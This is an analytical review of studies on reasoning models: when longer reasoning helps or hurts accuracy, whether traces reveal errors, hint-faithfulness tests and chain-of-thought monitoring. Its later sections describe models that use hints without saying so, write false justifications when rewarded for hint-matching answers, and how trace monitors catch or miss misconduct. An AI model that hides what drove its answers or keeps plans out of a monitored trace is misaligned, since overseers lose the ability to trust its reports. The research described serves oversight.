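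Training probably explains a model's default preference for formal logic or everyday judgement better than its reasoning trace does. When asked to write out their steps, two of the non-reasoning models moved towards formal logic and one towards everyday judgement, but all three still sided with everyday judgement more often. This fits the earlier result that training on thinking traces shifted Olmo towards the literal meaning of "some", even though it wrote no reasoning during the test.

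### Theory of mind and a token limit

Theory of mind is the ability to work out what other people believe, want or intend. *To Think or Not To Think, That is The Question* compared five pairs of reasoning and non-reasoning models on three benchmarks of this ability. The non-reasoning model in each pair scored 0.5 to 5.7 percentage points higher on ToMATO, which uses conversations between characters, but 0.6 to 5.5 points lower on ToMBench, which covers a wider range of mental states.

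Results were more extreme on the third benchmark, HiToM, whose hardest questions nest beliefs four deep (what Anna thinks Ben thinks Carla thinks Dan thinks). OpenAI's o3 scored 14 points higher than GPT-4o, but DeepSeek-R1 scored 14.5 points lower than DeepSeek-V3. The paper attributes such losses to a "slow thinking collapse", because wrong answers came mostly from long responses and o3's score fell from 83.8% at its lowest effort setting to 69.3% at its highest.

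The token limit may be a simpler explanation. The researchers capped output at 2,048 tokens wherever they could, and reasoning models often use far more than that. DeepSeek-R1's errors on HiToM cluster at 8,000 to 10,000 characters, which is about 2,000 tokens of English text. Many of these responses may have been cut off before the model gave an answer.

An experiment meant to show that long reasoning does harm also fits this explanation. When the researchers stopped Qwen3-8B's reasoning at 1,500 tokens and made it answer, its accuracy rose from 48.1% to 70.6%, well above the 55.8% it scored with reasoning off. Removing the list of possible answers also helped the reasoning models. The researchers took this as a sign that the models had been matching options instead of working out the answer, but the models may also have finished sooner because they no longer discussed up to 15 options one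 by one. Until someone repeats the tests with a higher limit, the HiToM losses are weak evidence on whether reasoning harms theory of mind.

### Five brainteasers per category

*BrainBench* (Tang, 2026) tested eight models on 100 questions meant to be easy for people. One question is whether to walk or drive to return a rental car to an agency across the street. The answer is to drive, because the agency needs the car. Thinking raised GPT-5.4's accuracy from 70.7% to 74.0% and Claude Opus 4.6's from 77.3% to 80.3%.

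The changes within categories look much larger. On naive physics, which tests common misconceptions, GPT-5.4 scored 26.7 points lower with thinking. But each of the 20 categories has only five questions. Tang reports ten runs per question, though the totals are out of 300 answers per model, which means three runs. Each category then has 15 answers per model, so a drop of 26.7 points is four more wrong answers. If a single question went from right to wrong in all three runs, the category score would fall by 20 points.

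Thinking also hurts the two models on different tasks. Opus did not change on naive physics, but it lost 20 points on questions about the scope of a word, such as "exactly" versus "at least", where GPT-5.4 gained 13.3. The gains are more consistent, since both models improved by at least 20 points on questions about social intent and on questions that contain their own answer.

Even the overall benefit of thinking on *BrainBench* is uncertain, because thinking lowered accuracy on a Chinese translation of the same questions, from 70.7% to 65.7% for GPT-5.4 and from 83.3% to 80.0% for Opus. *BrainBench* is therefore weak evidence that thinking helps with brainteasers overall or that it lowers accuracy on any particular kind.

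### Longer reasoning about a trivial question

A longer reasoning trace could make an answer worse in at least three ways. The model could use irrelevant information, apply a familiar method to a question it doesn't fit, or reach the right answer and then abandon it.

In *Inverse Scaling in Test-Time Compute*, Gema, Hägele and colleagues (2025) built tasks on which accuracy falls as the reasoning trace gets longer. The simplest task asks how many fruits you have, and the correct answer is always 2. The prompt starts with "You have an apple and an orange" and then gives one to five irrelevant statements, often about probabilities, before the question.

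With little or no reasoning, the models were almost always right. As Claude Opus 4 reasoned for longer, its accuracy fell from nearly 100% to between 85% and 90%. In the traces, a model starts working with the irrelevant numbers, considers the simple answer, and then goes back to the numbers because it is trying to use everything in the prompt.

Gema and colleagues varied the amount of reasoning in two ways. They asked the model for more or less reasoning, which produced the result for Opus, and they sampled five responses to each question and ranked them by length. On questions with five irrelevant statements, DeepSeek-R1's shortest responses were right about 70% of the time and its longest 30%. The ranking is weaker evidence that length causes errors, because a model that has already gone wrong may write more. On logic-grid puzzles, longer responses were less accurate for every model, yet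 Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Opus 4 and o3-mini did better when asked for more reasoning.

Another version of the counting task tests whether models apply familiar methods where they don't belong. Models are given a 50.7% chance that at least two people in a room of *n* share a birthday, and must then give the number of rooms, which is 1. They often recognised the birthday paradox and started to apply its solution. Adding irrelevant statements tended to *raise* accuracy, most clearly for o3. Gema and colleagues suggest that the extra text made the famous puzzle harder to recognise, so the model was more likely to answer the actual question. A model might reasonably interpret such a strange question as a typing mistake, but that would make the improvement from irrelevant text hard to explain.

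A third task asked models to predict students' grades from their habits. Study time was by far the best predictor, with a correlation of 0.73 with grades. As Opus 4 reasoned for longer, its predictions depended less on study time and more on sleep and stress, which are plausible but much less informative. Including the grades of 8 or 16 other students in the prompt largely corrected this. Long reasoning therefore seems to be able to lead a model away from a sensible first guess when the prompt contains no such evidence.

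These effects do not occur on every task. Longer reasoning did not lower accuracy on ordinary arithmetic benchmarks, including one that adds irrelevant sentences to word problems. o3 improved as it reasoned for longer on a version of the fruit question that used Python snippets as the irrelevant material.

### Irrelevant and misleading text

Lee, Jo and colleagues (2026) extended this work to 11 existing benchmarks in *Lost in the Noise*. They added a random document, a random chat history or a "hard negative" (a passage written to resemble the question without helping to answer it). With hard negatives, the average score of Gemini 2.5 Pro fell from 77.8 to 48.0. The more closely the added text resembled the question, the longer the reasoning traces and the lower the accuracy. Longer added text did not produce longer traces, so the extra reasoning seems to come from the resemblance.

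The study's largest figure, an 80.6% drop for a small model trained on DeepSeek-R1's traces, depends heavily on its use of the harmonic mean. A single score near zero can pull that mean down almost to zero, and this model scored 0.8% on one tool-use test. With an ordinary average, the drop is about 45%. The study also includes no matched comparison between reasoning and non-reasoning models, so it shows that distractors lower reasoning models' scores but not that reasoning makes the drop larger.

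*Thinking in a Crowd* (Zhao, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) tested two hybrid models with thinking off and on. The models answered 6,828 school science questions accompanied by short notes that were helpful, irrelevant or misleading. The table gives their accuracy in each mode.

| Notes in the prompt | Qwen3-8B: off | on | Hunyuan-7B: off | on |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 86.4% | 96.2% | 70.1% | 83.1% |
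| One irrelevant | 85.5% | 94.7% | 73.3% | 82.5% |
| One misleading | 76.2% | 79.9% | 69.7% | 71.2% |
| Two misleading | 74.9% | 77.0% | 63.6% | 62.5% |
| One helpful, one misleading | 85.8% | 93.0% | 74.4% | 83.3% |

Two misleading notes lowered Qwen's score by 19 points with thinking on and 11 with it off. This is partly because the thinking mode had more right answers to lose, but it also lost a larger fraction of them (20% against 13%). Thinking still gave the higher score in every condition except Hunyuan with two misleading notes, so leaving it on is generally the better choice for a user who can't tell whether the notes are reliable.

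Some of these mistakes are also understandable. One misleading note defines a paradox as an exaggeration, and is followed by a question about whether a sentence is a paradox. A model that accepts this definition is relying on what the user wrote, much as the models in the workplace chat relied on the analyst. Irrelevant notes hardly affected either mode, so the mistakes come mostly from text that seems relevant to the answer.

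### Right answers lost along the way

In *Thinking Past the Answer*, Caldarella, Talon and colleagues (2026) measured how often models abandon a right answer. They cut each reasoning trace at every line break and made the model answer from what it had written so far. They counted a case as "harmful overthinking" if any of these early answers was right and the final one was wrong.

On the science questions in GPQA, Qwen3 scored 37.0% without reasoning and 55.8% with its normal reasoning trace. It would have scored 77.9% if it had always stopped at its first right answer. The 22.1-point difference between the last two scores is the rate of harmful overthinking, the share of questions on which the model reached a right answer but didn't end with one. On the AIME 2025 mathematics competition, the rate was 33.3%.

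These rates overstate how often a model knows the answer and then loses it. A GPQA question has only four options and Qwen3's traces averaged about 125 steps, so a trace can reach the right option by chance. Lucky guesses inflate pass@k at large *k* in the same way. Caldarella and colleagues reply that harmful overthinking was more common on questions without options (24%), where lucky guesses are rarer, than on multiple-choice questions (11%). This is a reasonable argument that chance alone doesn't explain the rates, though the two kinds of question may also differ in difficulty.

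The score of 77.9% also can't be achieved in practice, because finding the best stopping point requires knowing the right answer. Stopping models that interpret images as soon as their answer had stayed the same for two steps lowered average accuracy from 66.5% to 63.2%, because further reasoning corrected more errors than it introduced.

Comparing final answers with thinking on and off avoids counting lucky intermediate guesses. In Zhao and colleagues' study, Qwen3-8B without any notes got 1.05% of questions right only with thinking off and 10.91% right only with thinking on. For Hunyuan, the figures were 7.50% and 20.45%. For each error it added, thinking therefore fixed about ten in Qwen but fewer than three in Hunyuan.

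Reasoning may have a worse overall effect on factual recall. *Mitigating Factual Hallucination in Large Reasoning Models via Mixed-Mode Advantage Regularization* (2026) compares the same model's answers to factual questions with and without thinking, and also finds that thinking corrects some answers and makes others wrong. The paper suggests that when a model is unsure of a fact, further thinking adds no new evidence but gives it more chances to confuse one person or place with another. A model can check a doubtful step in mathematics by redoing it, but it can't work out a date it fails to recall.

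### Questions that a model should not answer

When a question lacks a necessary detail, a model should abstain from answering and either point this out or ask for the detail. *Rewarding Efficient Reasoning Improves Abstention on Underspecified Tasks in Reasoning Models* (Tsvilodub, Höth and colleagues, 2026) compared reasoning and instruction-tuned versions of six model families on answerable and unanswerable questions. Some of the unanswerable questions were school arithmetic problems with one quantity removed. The reasoning versions were better at answering than at abstaining, and the reverse was true of the instruction-tuned versions.

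If a model answered better but abstained just as often, that gap would still widen, so the gap alone exaggerates the harm. The traces give more direct evidence of a problem, because the reasoning models typically identified the missing information within the first quarter of the trace and then kept reasoning. By contrast, 83 people spent about as long on unanswerable questions as on answerable ones.

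Training is a plausible cause of this failure. Under the reward that DeepSeek used for R1-Zero, "I don't know" earns no more than a wrong answer, and a guess is sometimes right. If every training problem has an answer, abstaining never earns more than guessing. Tsvilodub and colleagues retrained four small reasoning models with a reward for abstaining correctly and a penalty for continuing to reason once the trace had established whether information was missing. Abstention improved by 14.7% on average, and traces became 44% shorter. The training questions came from the same two benchmarks as the test questions, so the improvement might be smaller on other benchmarks. Still, the result suggests that the failure comes from how developers train reasoning models rather than from reasoning itself, which would support the artefact view.

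The best within-model comparison is *DeclineCraft* (Thakur, Saparov and Ribeiro, 2026), which tested 13 models with thinking on and off. Its 300 questions were about Minecraft features that appeared in the game's online documentation after a cut-off date, and models answered correctly by admitting that they lacked the information. When models had no access to documents, thinking lowered the rate of correct abstention by 14 points on average. The fall was significant in eight models, and no model showed a significant rise.

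When a model stopped abstaining, it usually denied that the thing in the question exists. For example, copper horse armour provides 4 armour points. When asked how many it provides, Qwen3-32B with thinking on replied that the item was not recognised in the game and so would provide 0 points, even with passages from the older documentation in its prompt.

Thakur and colleagues report that the result for thinking changes if they count such denials as abstentions instead of failures. Counting them as failures seems right for a reply like Qwen's, which gives the user a false fact and a wrong number. When the models could consult retrieved documents, the effect of thinking varied by model. *Knowing When to Abstain* (2026) reports a smaller effect in the same direction on medical questions, where thinking made Qwen slightly more accurate and slightly less likely to abstain.

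In *PhantomBench* (2026), which asks about terms and entities that don't exist, reasoning models invented answers more often than non-reasoning models. They did better than those models when asked directly whether something existed, but worse when asked for its meaning, date or place, which implied that it existed. A larger reasoning budget did not make invented answers more common. GPT-OSS-20B invented fewer answers at the medium reasoning setting than at the low one, although many of the longer traces at the medium setting exceeded the token limit.

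A model that denies a real item or describes an imaginary one is giving a definite answer when it should express doubt. *From Twisted Facts to Rogue Agents* (2026) finds that this confidence can also be useful. When Qwen3 models had to find false statements in existing text, thinking helped them locate and correct more of the errors, and on one of the two test sets it also made them less likely to answer "uncertain". A model can use its reasoning trace to check a written claim against what it knows, but this helps less if it doesn't know the fact.

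### Newer models

Many of the most striking losses occurred in models released in 2025 or earlier. The newest models Gema and colleagues tested included Claude Opus 4 and o3, and the theory-of-mind comparisons used o3, DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen3. Neither study shows whether current models still make these errors.

Thinking still made two models from early 2026, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6, worse at predicting what would happen next in an artificial world. *HalluWorld* (2026) described such worlds in the prompt and asked the models questions about them. On questions they could answer by reading the description carefully, thinking reduced Sonnet's error rate from 2.8% to 1.1% and Opus's from 3.7% to 1.7%. On predictions, it raised Sonnet's error rate from 19.7% to 24.0% and Opus's from 20.1% to 25.2%. *HalluWorld* suggests that a longer trace gives a model more opportunities to invent plausible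 intermediate events.

Models also do not clearly get better at abstaining as they improve in other ways. Across all 27 models in *DeclineCraft*, neither size nor release date was significantly associated with correct abstention, although the result for release date also changes if denials count as abstentions. The larger models answered the answerable questions more accurately, so knowing more does not seem to help models recognize what they don't know.

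## Whether the written reasoning reveals the error

When a model gets a question wrong, its trace may help a reader tell that the answer is wrong, find the step where the reasoning failed, or identify the true cause of the mistake. A trace can help with one of these without helping with the others. For example, a long, hesitant trace may suggest an error even if no step looks false, and a trace with an obviously false step may omit the hint in the prompt that led to it. Traces are most useful for telling that an answer is wrong, mainly because wrong answers tend to come with longer traces. Reasoning models' traces also include what influenced the answer more often than non-reasoning models' written reasoning does, though they still omit a lot.

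### Doubt as a warning sign

*Amplified Does Not Mean Predictive* compared thinking and instruction-tuned models on six benchmarks, three of them with images. It used 15 models, each with 3 to 9 billion parameters. GPT-4o read 15,282 of their responses and marked which of nine behaviours each one contained. For each behaviour, the study calculated

lift = accuracy when the behaviour is present − accuracy when it is absent

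The table gives four of the nine. A response has well-calibrated confidence if the certainty it expresses matches the strength of its reasoning.

| Behaviour | How often: thinking | How often: comparison | Lift, text | Lift, images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expressing doubt | 25–85% | 4–28% | −13.9 points | −16.1 points |
| Testing alternatives | 22–52% | 4–18% | +1.0 | +1.0 |
| Self-correction | 21–55% | 3–15% | +12.4 | +20.1 |
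| Well-calibrated confidence | about equal | about equal | +79.6 | +72.2 |

Models trained to reason express much more doubt in their responses, but responses that express doubt are somewhat less likely to be right. This could be because models express more doubt on hard questions. To test this, the researchers sampled eight responses from thinking and instruction-tuned versions of Qwen3-4B on each of 250 MATH-500 problems, then compared responses to the same problem. In the thinking version, responses with and without doubt differed in accuracy by only 0.6 points. In the instruction-tuned version, responses with doubt were 9.4 points less accurate. Doubt in a thinking model's trace may therefore be a sign that a question is hard, but it is little help in judging whether that particular attempt failed.

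Models can also express doubt before reinforcement learning. The study compared two Olmo 3 models that share a base model and had so far been fine-tuned only on example responses. The one trained on thinking traces expressed doubt in 33.1% of its responses, and the other in 1.0%. Some of the doubt that reasoning models express may be a style they copied from their training examples.

### A judge that knows the answer

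GPT-4o saw the correct answer when it marked the responses, which may partly explain why the result for well-calibrated confidence looks like a much better warning sign. On the text benchmarks, 99.6% of the responses it marked as well calibrated were right. A judge model with access to the correct answer could easily mark a response as overconfident because it was wrong, so the label would partly reflect whether the answer was right. *Does CoT-Pass@k Really Check the CoT?* (2026) cites evidence that judge models tend to confirm the final answer instead of checking the steps.

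The researchers checked the labels against three other judge models, which agreed with GPT-4o moderately to well on this label, and against a manual review of 120 responses, which agreed with 95% of its decisions on six behaviours. But agreement doesn't rule out the bias if everyone who marked the responses knew the answer, and comparing responses to the same problem doesn't remove it. Running the judge again without the answer would show how much of the lift remains. Until that is done, we can't tell from the figure what a reader who lacks the answer could learn from a model's confidence. The results for doubt and self-correction are more trustworthy, because a judge can recognise both without knowing whether the answer is right.

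### Mistakes that don't decide the answer

A model may fix a mistake that appears in its written reasoning, so a visible mistake doesn't necessarily mean the final answer is wrong. The study's recovery rate is the share of right answers among responses in which the judge found at least one failure, such as an invalid inference or a factual error.

| Benchmark | Thinking | Instruction-tuned |
|---|---|---|
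| MATH-500 | 40.8% | 17.8% |
| MMLU-Pro | 16.8% | 6.3% |
| LogiQA2 (logical arguments) | 11.1% | 24.5% |
| VisualPuzzles | 23.0% | 8.4% |
| MathVista (mathematics with images) | 45.9% | 47.5% |
| MMMU (exam questions with images) | 32.9% | 33.8% |

If a reader finds a mistake in a thinking model's response on MATH-500, the answer still has about a 41% chance of being right. A mistake in an instruction-tuned model's response is a much stronger sign that the answer is wrong. The pattern reverses on LogiQA2, where the instruction-tuned models skipped necessary steps more often (34.2% of responses against 20.3%) but scored higher overall (58.4% against 54.1%). The paper suggests that quickly recognising the form of an argument helps on this benchmark.

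These rates overstate how often models repair their mistakes. The judge's list of seven failures includes the "lucky guess", defined as a right answer with wrong reasoning, so every lucky guess counts as a recovery. A comparison among responses with at least one failure gives better evidence of real repair. Those with self-correction ended in a right answer 39 percentage points more often than those without it. This gap may also be overstated, because a judge that has the right answer may be more likely to count a correction that led to it.

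### Length as a sign of uncertainty

The simplest warning sign of an error is a long reasoning trace. On four benchmarks, *U-Space* (2026) found that the median incorrect trace was 1.33 to 4.79 times as long as the median correct one. The lengths of correct and incorrect traces overlapped heavily, so length is more useful for estimating the error rate of a large batch of answers than for judging a single answer.

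On MATH-500, response length predicted errors about equally well in Althoubi's reasoning and non-reasoning configurations. He measured the chance that a wrong response is longer than a right one, where 0.5 means length is no help. His four reasoning configurations averaged 0.872 and his four non-reasoning ones 0.878. The highest score came from Gemma 3 27B, which has no reasoning training. Althoubi had predicted in writing that he would see the same pattern as a study he cites by Devic and colleagues, which concluded that length is informative only in models trained to reason. On the same measure, reasoning models in that study scored 0.62–0.79 and base models 0.56–0.60.

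He attributes the disagreement to the question format. On multiple-choice questions, which resemble those Devic and colleagues used, his scores lay between 0.521 and 0.798. On mathematics problems with open answers, they lay between 0.757 and 0.965. A model's responses to competition problems vary greatly in length, so length can be more informative there.

The number of doubtful expressions in a response mostly reflects its length. Counting expressions such as "maybe", "wait" and "perhaps" in Qwen3-8B's MATH-500 responses gave a score of 0.807. After Althoubi removed the part of the count that length could predict, the score fell to 0.474, slightly worse than chance. A reader who distrusts a trace because it contains many uses of "wait" may just be reacting to its length.

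A long reasoning trace may mostly be a sign that the question is hard. In Hägele and colleagues' tests, longer responses to the same question were about as accurate as shorter ones. On Gema and colleagues' counting task, they were much less accurate. Whether a long trace makes a particular attempt more likely to be wrong therefore seems to depend on the task.

### Signs inside the model

A model's activations may also indicate an error that its written reasoning doesn't reveal. Yuan, Su and colleagues (2026), in *Hidden Error Awareness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, trained probes to predict from a model's activations whether its step-by-step solution would be wrong. For Qwen2.5-3B, the probe rated a wrong solution as more likely to be wrong than a right one 95% of the time. The model's stated confidence barely distinguished the two, averaging 4.55 out of 5 for wrong solutions and 4.87 for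 right ones.

Yuan and colleagues' evidence from the text is too weak to support their conclusion that models detect their own errors and conceal them. After the first step of a solution, the probe scored 0.79 and a classifier that read the text scored 0.59. But the classifier only considered which words appeared, so it couldn't have detected a false equation. A careful human reader might have done much better.

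The probe might also be detecting hard problems instead of errors. To test this, the researchers compared right and wrong solutions to the same problem. The probe still rated the wrong ones as clearly more suspect in three of four non-reasoning models. In their one reasoning model, a 7-billion-parameter model trained on DeepSeek-R1's traces, it rated the right ones as slightly more suspect, although only 14 problems had both right and wrong solutions. The probe scored 0.85 on this model overall, so the model's activations do predict failure, but perhaps only because they reflect the problem's difficulty.

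### Finding the step that went wrong

A reader who suspects an error still has to find it. In *Are Reasoning LLMs Robust to Interventions on Their Chain-of-Thought?* (von Recum, Girrbach and Akata, 2026), models read flawed step-by-step solutions and had to name the first wrong step. The closest comparison of a reasoning and a non-reasoning model is between the separately trained Thinking and Instruct versions of one Qwen3 model.

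| Task in the flawed solution | Qwen3-30B Thinking | Qwen3-30B Instruct | o3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sorting words | 50.8% | 2.8% | 64.3% |
| Closing brackets | 38.1% | 15.2% | 88.7% |
| Logical deduction | 76.8% | 57.2% | 82.7% |
| Arithmetic | 76.4% | 76.0% | 91.0% |
| Tracking swapped objects | 83.8% | 82.9% | 92.0% |

The Thinking version was much better on three tasks and about equal on the other two. The Instruct version scored only 2.8% on word sorting, possibly because it misread the format. Even o3 missed the first wrong step in over a third of the word-sorting solutions, although each step is easy to check by hand.

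Another approach looks for the error in the probabilities of the tokens. If a model gives four possible next tokens the probabilities *p*₁ to *p*₄, its uncertainty is

entropy = −Σ *p*ᵢ ln *p*ᵢ

Entropy is 1.39 if four outcomes are equally likely, and 0.17 if one has a probability of 97% and the others 1% each. *How Language Models Fail* (Thoria, Jafari and colleagues, 2026) used entropy and four similar measures to predict whether a trace would end in a wrong answer. It made the prediction from the first 128 tokens, then from longer openings of up to 2,048 tokens, and finally from the whole trace.

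One paper distinguishes two kinds of failure. In a "committed" failure, the model settles on a wrong approach early, so an opening portion of the reasoning trace predicts the failure better than the whole trace does. In "persistent uncertainty", the prediction keeps improving until the end of the trace. The paper classifies 14 of 23 combinations of model and benchmark as committed and 9 as persistent uncertainty, and reports that the paper's own predictions held in 20 of the 23.

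That count overstates the support for the prediction that an opening would do better than the whole trace. A combination counted as committed only if an opening did better, so the prediction had to hold for all 14 in that group. Of the other nine, six behaved as predicted. Choosing the best of several openings also favours the openings, because one may do better by chance. The average advantage was 0.013 on a scale from 0 to 1. The evidence for two distinct kinds of failure is therefore weak, and even a clear result would identify a stretch of hundreds of tokens rather than a particular step.

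Token probabilities seem to contain some information about failure. *Tracing Uncertainty in Language Model "Reasoning"* (2026) also finds that how uncertainty changes along a trace helps predict whether the answer is right. But sampling several answers is a better check. Thoria and colleagues scored how well each signal identifies failures on GPQA, and the score was about 0.42 for token probabilities and 0.78 for agreement among 15 answers. Combining the two raised the score by 0.026 to 0.045, which could be chance.

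### Traces altered midway

If a model's answer depends on the steps in its trace, changing a step should change the answer. Researchers test this by stopping a model partway through a trace, inserting an error and letting it continue. *From Decorative to Load-Bearing* (2026) distinguishes three reactions. The model may carry on as if the false step weren't there, explicitly correct it, or follow it to a wrong answer, and the false step explains the answer only in the last case.

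Von Recum and colleagues altered the traces of nine reasoning models with up to 32 billion parameters. They chose 600 mathematics problems that every model had solved, stopped each trace at five points between 10% and 90% of its length, and made one of seven changes. Some changes added errors, such as a wrong step or an invented mathematical fact. Others added irrelevant text, such as a paragraph from Wikipedia, and one only reworded the trace. Each model then continued each of its own altered traces eight times.

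In most cases, at least five of the eight continuations still reached the right answer on nearly all the problems. The smallest model, with 1.5 billion parameters, recovered least well, and early changes did more harm than late ones. Even when the researchers inserted five wrong steps, with some reasoning between them, the two strongest models stayed above 99% accuracy.

These results probably overstate how well models recover from their own mistakes. The models had already solved every problem, and a different model, Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct, wrote the false steps. A model that makes its own mistake may be prone to repeat it when checking. Some of the inserted errors may also not have been errors. One problem asks for a two-digit number that, with a 5 placed in front, becomes 12 less than nine times the original. The paper's example of a false step for this problem correctly sets 500 plus the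 original number equal to nine times the original minus 12.

Doubt mattered more here than in the comparison of right and wrong answers. Normally about 15% of sentences in the traces expressed doubt. That share rose sharply after most changes to a trace, then returned to normal within about five sentences. Rewording the trace in a more assertive style lowered it to about 7%, and this harmless-looking change reduced accuracy more consistently than inserting errors did. A smoother trace can therefore come from a model that is less likely to catch its mistakes.

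The researchers also tried to induce doubt by adding "Wait" after each change on a set of logic problems. Adding it after a wrong step raised the share of problems solved by less than one percentage point. Adding it after the start of an unrelated line of thought, inserted early, raised the share by 20.5 points. The word seems to be much more effective at helping a model return to the question than at helping it find a false step.

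Small general-purpose models cope much worse with inserted errors. In *Fragile Thoughts*, Aravindan and Kejriwal (2026) gave 13 models the beginning of a solution to a grade-school word problem, sometimes with a false equation such as 9 × 4 = 15. Small models lost 50–60% of their accuracy, and larger ones lost much less. Reasoning models of about 8 billion parameters did far better in von Recum and colleagues' tests, but they were continuing their own traces, not a solution someone else had started. The results suggest that reasoning training helps models recover, but the tests are too different to show how much.

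*Decoding the Critique Mechanism in Large Reasoning Models* (2026) reports that after an error is inserted into the trace, reasoning models often give the right answer even though the trace contains no correction. A reader who checked every step of such a trace would find a real error and wrongly reject the answer.

### Hints that change the answer

To test whether a trace reveals the true cause of an answer, researchers need to know that cause, so they usually create one. They ask a multiple-choice question, then ask it again with a hint, such as a statement that a Stanford professor favours B. If the model switches to B, the hint was probably the cause, and the trace should mention it. A common measure of faithfulness is the share of switched answers whose traces mention the hint.

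The best-known result comes from an Anthropic experiment in April 2025. When the models used a hint, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned it 25% of the time on average and DeepSeek-R1 39%, according to the Brazilian magazine Exame (2026). In a second experiment, the researchers rewarded models for choosing wrong answers that matched the hints. The models often wrote false justifications for these answers and didn't mention the hints. A false justification is worse for a reader than an omission because it directs attention to the wrong place.

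These figures are for two models from early 2025, and newer measurements are mostly higher. *Lie to Me* (Young, 2026) tested 12 open reasoning models on 498 questions with six kinds of hint and examined 10,276 switched answers. The models mentioned the hint in 69.7% of these cases, ranging from 39.7% for ByteDance's Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale. Size made little difference. The models most often mentioned hints that involved breaking rules, such as a stolen answer key (79.4%), and least often mentioned a claim that they had chosen the same answer before (35.5%).

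DeepSeek-R1 scored 74.8% in Young's tests, up from 39% in earlier ones. Young suggests that the new hints were more explicit, that the model may have changed since, and that his judge accepted a broader range of mentions. The judging method can greatly affect the result. The rate was 53.9% when Claude Sonnet 4 decided whether a trace depended on the professor's opinion, but 97.3% with a procedure that first searched for phrases such as "the professor believes". Many traces evidently mention the professor without making clear that the opinion decided the answer. The rise in DeepSeek-R1's score is therefore weak evidence that models have become more faithful.

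### The same test on non-reasoning models

Non-reasoning models do much worse on this test than reasoning models. *Are DeepSeek R1 And Other Reasoning Models More Faithful?* (Chua and Evans, 2025) compared three reasoning models with seven non-reasoning ones, all prompted to think step by step. A response counted only if the judge found that it described the hint's influence, rather than just repeating the hint.

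| Hint | Qwen QwQ | Gemini 2.0 thinking | DeepSeek-R1 | Best non-reasoning model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A professor's opinion | 47% | 68% | 59% | 13% |
| A black square beside one option | 17% | 35% | 25% | 3% |
| A long argument for one option | 16% | 47% | 34% | 2% |

DeepSeek-V3, which shares a base model with R1, described the professor's influence in 7% of cases, compared with 59% for R1. When the hint was a user asking "Are you sure?" after the first answer, all the models described its influence in close to 0% of cases.

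Chua and Evans suggest that the difference comes from training. Developers often train non-reasoning models to produce explanations that people like, and people may dislike an explanation that admits to following a hint. R1's main training rewarded right answers regardless of how it reached them. As evidence, Chua and Evans had GPT-4o score pairs of responses, and it gave higher scores to the ones that hid the hint. This evidence is indirect because GPT-4o only stood in for the systems developers actually use.

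A non-reasoning model's explanation is part of its reply to the user, while a reasoning model's trace comes before the reply. Young searched traces and final answers for words related to the hints, and found them in about 87.5% of traces but only 28.6% of final answers. For GPT-OSS-120B, the figures were 93.0% and 0%. Reasoning models may therefore disclose more than non-reasoning models mainly in their traces, which many users never read. R1 is a partial exception, since 72.5% of its final answers contained such words.

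### A hint that acts without being named

In *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (2025; presented at ACL in July 2026), Zaman and Srivastava argue that an unmentioned hint doesn't always mean the trace is unfaithful, because a trace is a compressed account that can leave out a hint and still contain the steps that produced the answer.

They separate two routes by which a hint could act, using *P*, the probability that the model gives the hinted answer:

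direct effect = *P*(prompt with hint, original trace) − *P*(original prompt, original trace)

indirect effect = *P*(original prompt, trace written after the hint) − *P*(original prompt, original trace)

Suppose *P* is 5% without the hint. Adding the hint but keeping the original trace raises *P* to 20%, a direct effect of 15 points. Leaving the hint out but using the trace the model wrote after seeing it raises *P* from 5% to 45%, an indirect effect of 40 points. In this hypothetical case, most of the hint's influence passes through the trace, even if the trace never mentions the hint.

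With the professor hint, the indirect effect (the hint's effect on the answer through the written reasoning) was clearly above zero for all three small instruction-tuned models on all three question sets. But when the prompt contained the answer in hidden-looking tags, the traces of Qwen3-32B, a reasoning model run in thinking mode, made the hinted answer less likely on average. The hint must have influenced the answer by some other route, so those traces were poor guides to what caused the answer.

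Zaman and Srivastava also sampled many traces for each question. With the professor hint, the chance that at least one of 16 traces from Gemma 3 4B mentioned the hint was close to 90%. They take the rise with more samples as a sign that single traces are incomplete rather than unfaithful. But this chance rises with more samples for any model that sometimes mentions the hint, just as lucky guesses raise pass@k. If a model mentioned the hint in 13% of its traces, someone reading one trace would find no mention of it 87% of the time, yet the chance of at least one mention in 16 traces would be 89%.

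Their main objection is sound, because a missing mention doesn't prove that the steps had no effect on the answer. But an invented argument for B can also have a large indirect effect. If the professor's opinion leads a model to write a false argument for B, and that argument leads it to answer B, the steps did produce the answer. A reader can find the false step but won't learn that the professor's opinion prompted it.

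## How far visible reasoning can serve as a safety signal

A trace that omits a hint can still help someone watching for misconduct, who needs only some sign in the text when the model plans to do harm, not a full account of how it reached its answer. Monitorability measures how well this works. *Monitoring Monitorability* (Guan, Wang and colleagues, 2026) defines it as how accurately a monitor, usually another language model, can predict a specified property of a model's actions. Traces are good evidence about misconduct that takes a lot of planning, though less so for the newest models. They are much weaker evidence about mistakes the model doesn't notice.

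### The argument for reading traces

1. Seriously harmful misconduct is usually hard to carry out, so a model needs a long computation to plan it.
2. A model can't do that much computation internally, so part of it has to pass through the trace.
3. The trace stays readable, and the model can't easily keep its plans out of it.
4. A monitor that reads the trace understands it.
5. Therefore a monitor that reads traces will catch most serious misconduct.

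In *Chain of Thought Monitorability*, Korbak, Balesni and colleagues (2025) made an early joint case for this approach. They include researchers from OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic and the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models. Their conclusion is weaker than step 5. They expect monitors to miss some misconduct, warn that the method may stop working as training changes, and recommend using it alongside other safeguards.

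The argument has held up in tests where the model clearly needed its reasoning trace. In *Chain of Thought Monitoring Can Fail Even When CoT Is Necessary*, Bürger, Komorowski and colleagues (2026) know of two earlier studies that demonstrably met this condition, and both found perfect or nearly perfect monitorability.

Traces can also expose misconduct that actions alone do not. Guan and colleagues found that monitors with access to traces did better in practical settings than monitors that saw only actions, and that longer traces were usually easier to monitor. *Early work on monitorability evaluations* (2026), by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, similarly suggests that written reasoning may make problems such as cheating easier to detect.

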